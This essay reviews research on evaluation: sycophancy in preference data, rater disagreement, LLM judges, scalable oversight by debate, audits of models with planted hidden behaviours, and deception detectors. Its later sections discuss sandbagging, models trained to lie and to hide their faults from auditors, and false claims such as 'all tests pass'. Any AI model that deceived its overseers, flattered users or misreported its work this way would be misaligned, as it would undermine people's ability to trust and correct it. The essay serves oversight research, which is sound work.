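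They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also agree that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment is still reasonable evidence that hurried readers accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue for those answers, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

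People may also reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is a fault only if the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, across three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF used paid workers who imagined they had made the requests, Chatbot Arena used votes from its own visitors, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values.

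| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap between "more" and "less"** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

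People slightly preferred agreement on average, often when the user was right. The last row is more worrying because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly when users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid than when they made valid factual claims. The people in Community Alignment leaned slightly against agreement with the invalid moral claims. The collections differ in their raters, instructions and subject matter, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

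The largest gap also concerns claims whose invalidity is a matter of judgement, and a language model made that judgement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's verdict on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. Two other model graders also found a positive overall gap in all three collections, and the gap was smallest in Community Alignment.

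Training that rewards agreement with valid claims can still teach a model to agree with everyone, including users who are wrong, if users are right in most of the examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data with enough examples in which the better answer corrects the user.

Replacing the human raters with a model judge doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model against rubrics written by an AI. They chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. Training with rubrics that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than training with rubrics that played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

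## Whether disagreement between raters is error or information

When a rater prefers a wrong sum to a right one, the evaluator can confirm the mistake by checking the arithmetic. But when two raters label the same item differently and there is no independent answer to check, the evaluator has to work out whether one of them made a mistake or whether both labels are worth keeping.

### Four causes of disagreement

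Suppose someone posts "Nice driving, grandma" under a video of a minor crash. One rater labels the comment toxic and another doesn't. The second rater may have been tired and clicked without reading, or she may still be learning English and have taken "nice" as praise. Perhaps neither rater knows whether the writer was insulting a stranger or teasing a friend. Or perhaps both understood the comment the same way, but the second thinks jokes about age are harmless.

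The two labels look the same in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Remedy | Risk of treating it as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Discard the label and collect another | Random slips pass for a minority opinion |
| Lack of skill | Train the rater or find a better-qualified one | More raters of the same kind repeat the mistake |
| Ambiguous item | Add the missing context, clarify the instructions, or accept several labels | A model loses points for a reasonable answer |
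| Difference of values or taste | Keep both labels | The majority's taste becomes the "truth" |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, divides the causes of disagreement slightly differently, separating unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) has an example of each. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", raters may tag "Berlin" as a place or as an organisation, and a line in the guidelines would settle it. But if a comment contains a slur that some of its targets have reclaimed, raters may need to know who wrote it, which they can't learn from any guideline.

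Misjudging why raters disagree can be unfair to them as well as bad for the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the task was unclear.

### Evidence that separates the causes

The most direct test for carelessness is to give raters the same items again some time later. Someone who clicked at random will often change her answer, while someone with a settled opinion will usually repeat it. For yes-or-no labels, a simple model shows how much disagreement is left after allowing for slips. Let s be the share of items on which raters contradict themselves, and d the share on which two raters' settled views differ. If slips are independent and equally likely on every item, then

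observed disagreement = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s

If two raters disagree on 30% of items and each contradicts herself on 10% when rating them again, then d, the share of items on which their stable judgments differ, is 25%, so most of the disagreement is stable. If each contradicts herself on 30%, then d is zero, and inconsistency explains all of the disagreement.

Researchers rarely check whether a rater gives the same item the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting this check. One of their interviewees said of re-labelling, "I don't know that that's ever been done." No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement is inconsistency, though it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who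 re-read slides with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

Asking raters to label the same items again can't show whether they disagree because they lack skill or because they have different values, since a rater who mistakes "nice" for praise will probably do so again. To find out, the evaluator needs a known answer to compare the labels with, or a better-qualified rater who can explain the mistake.

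An evaluator can test for ambiguity by supplying the missing information and seeing whether disagreement falls. HealthBench allows a weaker version of this test, because physicians had separately agreed on tags for the kind of uncertainty in some of its conversations. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing context or unclear wording, 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps doctors easily agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is mixed. The cases also differ in other ways, and the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would probably reduce disagreement but leave most of it in place.

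Giving raters more instructions is a less reliable test of why they disagree than giving them more information, because a rule that mocking someone's age is toxic would end the disagreement even if it were over values.

The pattern of labels can also help distinguish ambiguity from carelessness, because ambiguity tends to produce the same few confusions repeatedly, while carelessness tends to produce confusions across all the labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Throughout the project, raters mostly confused "negative" with "neutral", which makes sense because the texts often criticise indirectly. In batches five to seven, agreement fell because raters began to confuse every pair of labels more often. The study attributes this to raters labelling mechanically and working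 at different times.

Researchers can also ask raters about their disagreements. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed and categorized theirs. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment that each side accepted as valid. This is good evidence that raw agreement rates can greatly overstate how much raters' judgments conflict, although annotators may be too polite to call a colleague's reading wrong.

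When raters disagree about which answer is better overall, asking them about separate qualities can help show why. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven people compare pairs of answers, both overall and on qualities such as clarity and level of detail. On 21 pairs chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them, the people agreed with one another 57.6% of the time about which answer was better and 92.8% of the time about the separate qualities. They mostly saw the same differences but weighted them differently, as people with different tastes would. The sample is tiny, but the researchers found a similar pattern among AI judges on thousands of pairs.

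High average agreement can hide disputes of fact. When two AI judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer was less harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. If one judge prefers an answer that it wrongly believes is more accurate, the disagreement is at least partly error, so evaluators should check the facts before treating the disagreement as a matter of taste.

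### Experts and crowd workers

Disagreement within a group of raters is visible in the data, but an evaluator who hires only one kind of rater can't see where another kind would disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured disagreement between kinds of rater using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had labelled each comparison.

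The two experts disagreed about half the time, so a majority label would often have depended on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, counting "tie" as a label, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 such comparisons and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

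These figures don't establish that experts and crowd workers have different standards, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also differ sometimes. Suppose every rater in both pools has a 65% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a 20% chance of calling a tie and a 15% chance of choosing the other answer. Two raters would disagree 51.5% of the time, about as often as the experts did. Two unanimous pairs would give different labels 23.2% of the time and name opposite winners 8.1% of the time, which is close to what Jha found. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would probably make chance differences less frequent than this, so some of the gap may well reflect a real difference between the pools. MultiPref's data aren't sufficient to measure how much, because it has only two raters from each pool per comparison.

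Despite these differences, the two pools' labels ranked the models in exactly the same order in both datasets, each of which covers six models. Averages can hold when individual labels don't because opposite errors cancel. Suppose the pools name opposite winners on 92 of 1,000 comparisons between models A and B. If the crowd favours A in 48 of these and B in 44, A's win rate differs by only 0.4 points between the pools. A developer who trains a model on the individual labels gets no such cancellation, because 92 of them point the other way if the developer hires the other pool. (Jha expects this to matter for training but didn't test it.)

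The cancellation is also incomplete. If the 92 had split 60 to 32, A's win rate would have moved by 2.8 points. In MultiPref, changing the pool moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With some 3,500 comparisons per model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, by a rough calculation. The larger observed spread is better evidence that the pools really differ than the item-level figures are.

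Whether such shifts change a ranking depends on how close the models are. Two models' shifts differ from each other by a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair in MultiPref were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, so the unchanged order was partly luck. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap would be

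1 − 0.80⁹ ≈ 0.87

Jha puts the probability that a ranking is disturbed at 0.86, and above 0.999 for 20 models. These estimates are extrapolated from six models, and a ranking counts as disturbed even if only the seventh and eighth models trade places. A developer needs to worry about who the raters were when choosing between two models a point apart, but not when the gap is 15 points.

Jha also asked three AI judges, two from Qwen and one from Google, to label a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that developers train such models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this. Another is that the experts' labels were noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. In either case, a judge's reported rate of agreement with humans is incomplete without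 a description of the raters.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

A rater can also find two labels acceptable. If the form allows only one, she has to pick, and her answer leaves out the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that this can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong LLM judge.

Suppose people label 100 comments as toxic or not. Thirty are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly fine, and 20 could reasonably be called either. When people have to choose, they label those 20 as fine. Judge A also labels them as fine, but because it rates them as clearly fine. Judge B rates them as open to either label but picks "toxic" when forced to choose, and it also mislabels four of the clear comments.

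| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label for the 20 comments | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Every reasonable label for the 20 comments | Both | Not toxic | Both |
| Agreement with people on single labels | – | 100% | 76% |
| Agreement with people on all reasonable labels | – | 80% | 96% |

Judge A looks perfect when scored against single labels. But a moderator who wants to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic would miss 20 of the 50 such comments with judge A. With judge B, the moderator would make the decision implied by people's labels on 96 of the 100 comments. Judge A is the better choice if the moderator wants to hide only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. Single labels can't show that the two policies require different judges, because a person who picks "not toxic" may also have accepted "toxic".

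Guerdan and colleagues tested nine AI judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that choosing a judge by its agreement with single labels could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their own method chose. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, ranking the judges by their agreement with single toxicity labels put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best.

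The word "really" depends on a simulation, because the researchers collected both kinds of label from the judges but only single labels from people. They had to assume how often a person who picked one label would also have accepted the other, so they tried a range of values. When that share was below roughly 20% to 30%, the best method based on single labels, which compares the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, did nearly as well as theirs. The 31% is therefore a worst case under plausible assumptions, and nobody has yet measured the effect using every label that real raters would accept.

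The remedies take little enough work to be worth using anyway. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. If a dataset already has single labels, collecting answers both with and without the "maybe" option for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their simulations.

### Safety ratings and raters' backgrounds

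When raters disagree because their values differ, their ratings should sometimes vary with their backgrounds. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested this at Google with 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, each a combination of one of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After they excluded raters flagged by attention checks, 637 remained. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

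Chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had already disagreed. Group differences were statistically clear but modest. The table gives the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from the other, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
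| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18 to 27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps shrank when people predicted how others would react, which suggests that part of the disagreement reflected the raters' own reactions rather than what the images showed.

Small average gaps between groups can still change verdicts on particular images. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the two panels' average scores. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in knowledge rather than values, because a person who recognises a stereotype about her own community can see a harm that others miss. If so, better information could correct the others'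 mistake.

Background also predicts an individual's views poorly. Black Gen Z raters were the most cohesive group, agreeing with one another about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall level of 0.24, their agreement with one another was only about 0.33. For women as a whole, the ratio was 1.04. The background traits that matter vary between datasets. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes another set of safety ratings in which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects.

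### Choosing a treatment

Adjudication makes sense when evidence or argument could settle the disagreement, as when one rater has misread a sarcastic comment. It makes much less sense for the joke about age, where a senior rater's ruling would only replace one opinion with another.

An evaluator should keep the full distribution of labels when raters are asked for their opinions, have all the context they need, and give much the same answers when asked again. If a rater finds several labels reasonable, the evaluator should record all of them, because when each rater has to pick one label, the evaluator can't tell whether the raters disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

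Results by group are worth reporting when a decision affects groups differently and an average would hide the difference. Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a group in which 80% find an image harmful, and 10% of everyone else does. Overall, 17% find it harmful, so the image passes. But reporting results by group requires many raters. In the Google study, each image had only about one rater from each of the 30 groups, so the researchers could compare the groups over hundreds of images but couldn't say what any group thought of a particular image. Choosing the groups in advance also helps, because among 30 groups a few will stand out by chance.

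An evaluator can find out which treatment a dataset needs by having the same raters label a few hundred of its items a second time and then explain the disagreements that remain. The raters need a long enough break to forget their first answers, but Harvey and colleagues found no agreed rule for how long that should be.

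## How to score what nobody can yet check

Asking raters to relabel items and explain their labels works only if they can judge the items, and sometimes nobody can. A mathematical argument may be too hard to check for anyone the evaluator can hire. Nobody will know whether a forecast about 2040 is right until then. An evaluator may be able to prove that a model's statement is false without knowing whether the model lied or made a mistake.

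Evaluators can score forecasts after the event, and a better expert may be able to follow an argument that other evaluators can't. But neither time nor expertise reveals whether a model lied, because that depends on the model's internal state, and a lie can use exactly the same words as a mistake.

Safety evaluators often face this last problem. Suppose a model does badly on a test of whether it could help someone build a weapon. It may lack the skill or be underperforming on purpose, and its developer would want to respond very differently in the two cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts such cases with flattery, which developers can measure and train away because it is visible in a model's answers. A model that deliberately deceives its developers might behave well while they are testing it.

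Evaluators have several substitutes for the missing ground truth, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Held-back answers

A developer may want to know whether non-experts, with an AI's help, could supervise a model that knows more than they do, but can't tell whether the supervision worked if nobody knows the right answers. Researchers therefore test supervision methods on questions that experts can answer and the non-experts can't, and withhold the experts' answers until the end. This design is called sandwiching because the model falls between the non-experts and the experts in ability. The closer the non-experts' results come to the experts', the better the supervision method.

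*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried the simplest method, letting people question a chatbot. It worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two sets of hard questions.

But people's scores can rise without them becoming better supervisors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. People got 28.4% right unaided and 38.3% after seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone got 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. Someone who copied the model would have scored almost as well as the assisted group and caught none of the model's errors. Results on the questions the model gets wrong are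 therefore much more informative than the overall score.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that if help from a model leads people to repeat its errors, training on their feedback may reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. More elaborate kinds of help haven't clearly solved this. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with reading long texts but not with three tests of spotting deception. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), none of the methods tested did better overall than letting people consult a strong model freely.

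Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to expose a model's errors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

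Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people and the other group had 80. The 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so it could be no better than guessing. The debate group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in groups, improved from 52% to 63%. That gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real effect more likely.

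AI judges benefited less reliably from reading the debates. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. The study used programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, and judges in those three accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them.

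Elasky and colleagues suggest checking for both conditions before relying on debate. But testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires questions with known answers. Anyone who uses debate on questions that no expert can answer has to assume that the critic still has an advantage there. Every test with held-back answers depends on a similar assumption. The experts' answers can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues took 147 of their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key has many errors.

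### Planted facts

Nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden tendency, but researchers can train one into it and see whether an auditor finds it. They usually do this because the ground truth for naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another invents citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The auditor succeeded if a model judge decided that any of the ten was right.

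| Extra tool given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time. The scoring also doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so the success rates don't show how many false alarms an auditor would raise about an ordinary model.

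For the same 14 behaviours, the auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden them. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind best represents the difficulty of auditing future models.

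Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internal activity still found some versions much more easily than others. Quirks mixed into the model's original training data were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. If natural faults arise during ordinary training, tests with faults added afterwards may make these tools look better than they are.

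Planting a behaviour can also make it too hard to find, because planting may damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same project. One tool, which translates internal activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one.

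Researchers can occasionally test an auditing method on a naturally occurring fault. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes generates false claims that it has run code, which it cannot do. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found some that trigger these claims, but none that trigger angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained the model on examples of each behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. They expected a behaviour the model already had to be easier to train than a new one. With 5% of those parameters, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full training, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

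This is encouraging, but the reference labels come from the earlier search, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. Kane and colleagues didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Consistency

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this idea to chess positions that people can't judge and events that haven't happened yet. The evaluator asks the model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and checks whether the model's answers fit that relation.

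Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a certain dam will fail by 2040 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more. There is no need to wait until 2040 to know that the model could have done better. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would get a better average Brier score whatever happens:

| | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
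|---|---|---|
| The dam fails | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| The dam doesn't fail | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Passing such a consistency check proves much less than failing it. A model that answers 50% to every question is consistent here, though its answers contain no information about dams. A model can also be consistent when its answers reflect a false belief or are deliberately deceptive.

### Agreement between models

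In the MMLU audit, when all 12 models disagreed with the answer key, that was excellent evidence that the key was wrong, but people could check the disputed questions afterwards. When nobody can check, agreement among models is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

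A standard formula for averages gives a rough idea of how much shared errors cost. If the correlation between any two models' errors is r, then n models are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, 15 models are worth 1.9, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Shared errors are also why a judge with no gold set can rank the worse of two models first.

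Using different models helps somewhat. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges drawn from several models, with different personas, improved from 58% to 64% after discussing a debate. Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%, which may be chance. But evaluators need questions with known answers to measure how independent the models' errors are, so on other questions they have to assume a degree of independence.

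### What a label of "deceptive" needs

Researchers who build lie detectors for AI usually define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception also requires that the speaker try to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labeling a model "deceptive" is therefore a claim about what it believes and intends, as well as what it said.

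Suppose a coding model says "all tests pass" when it hasn't run any tests.

| Explanation | Does it believe the statement? | Is it trying to mislead the user? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It confused a step it had planned with one it had done | Yes | No | Mistake |
| Training taught it to end every task with those words | Perhaps it has no belief either way | No | Reflex |
| It took the request as a story about a lazy programmer | No | No | Roleplay |
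| It wants the user to accept unfinished work | No | Yes | Deception |

The words are the same in all four cases. If an evaluator labels every case "deceptive", a detector can score well by flagging false statements, and one that responds only to real deception will score badly.

Researchers who study human deception can avoid this problem by asking people to lie. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes a dataset for which researchers paid people to write reviews of hotel stays they had only imagined. The researchers could assume that the writers knew they were making things up.

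Smith and colleagues argue that this can't be taken for granted with AI models, and that nobody yet has the reliable examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector. Apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining gets it let into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned to respond to a name. To distinguish deception from reflex, an evaluator has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as a deceiver's would.

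Roleplay is harder to rule out. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and assured the President that the documents were safe. This counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but the response reads like fiction written on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

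A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under questioning and was very hard to talk out of it. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was making an honest mistake.

Uncertainty about intentions makes this harder. We can infer that a dog that walks past an unguarded sausage probably hasn't noticed it, because we know that dogs want sausages. Nobody knows with similar confidence what language models want, if anything, so an evaluator has to infer both their beliefs and their aims from the same behaviour.

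### What researchers have tried since

Some researchers settle for detecting lies, which require a belief but no particular intention. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset called Liars' Bench. In the part used for training, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. This pattern is good evidence that the model knew the answer, but it doesn't rule out roleplay.

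*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) labels deception more cautiously. The model that assigns the labels may not infer deception from a wrong answer alone, and must answer "none" if an innocent explanation is plausible. This should prevent many false accusations, but it also gives well-hidden deception the same label as honesty.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector that infers what a model believes from its answers to five other questions and compares this with what the model says under pressure. On three parts of MASK, the detector had an AUC between 0.946 and 0.993. This is close to perfect agreement with MASK's labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Many of the remaining errors were disagreements about what counts as a lie. In one, the model continued a user's draft that said George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector treated this as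 asserting the claim, but the reference label didn't.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most direct response to Smith and colleagues. The team examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The team then trained 13 models of its own, keeping only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning.

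One kind of model believes that the user is a woman and denies it when asked. The researchers checked that this was more than a memorised denial by setting new tasks in which the belief would matter. The model used "allée", the feminine form, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Across such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on their trained belief about the user's gender 78% of the time.

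Cooney and colleagues then tested several detectors. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Reads internal activity after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
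| Uses replies to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The drop is large, although the first detector's 0.52 overstates it. Its AUC on the trained models was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its cut-off had been set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for these models.

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected the training examples for beliefs that appear in written reasoning, which favours a judge that reads it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that somebody can already detect, and may leave out the ones that matter most.

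Better evidence might come from models that take actions as well as produce text. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that it is still there, the deletion is some evidence of what the agent knew. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but warn that behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations, and that current models may not deceive strategically there at all.

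Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't think it has a certain goal. They find it more plausible that detectors could help as one of several tools in an audit. An evaluator can score a detector for that use by whether it helps auditors find harmful behaviour, which is easier to label than a lie.
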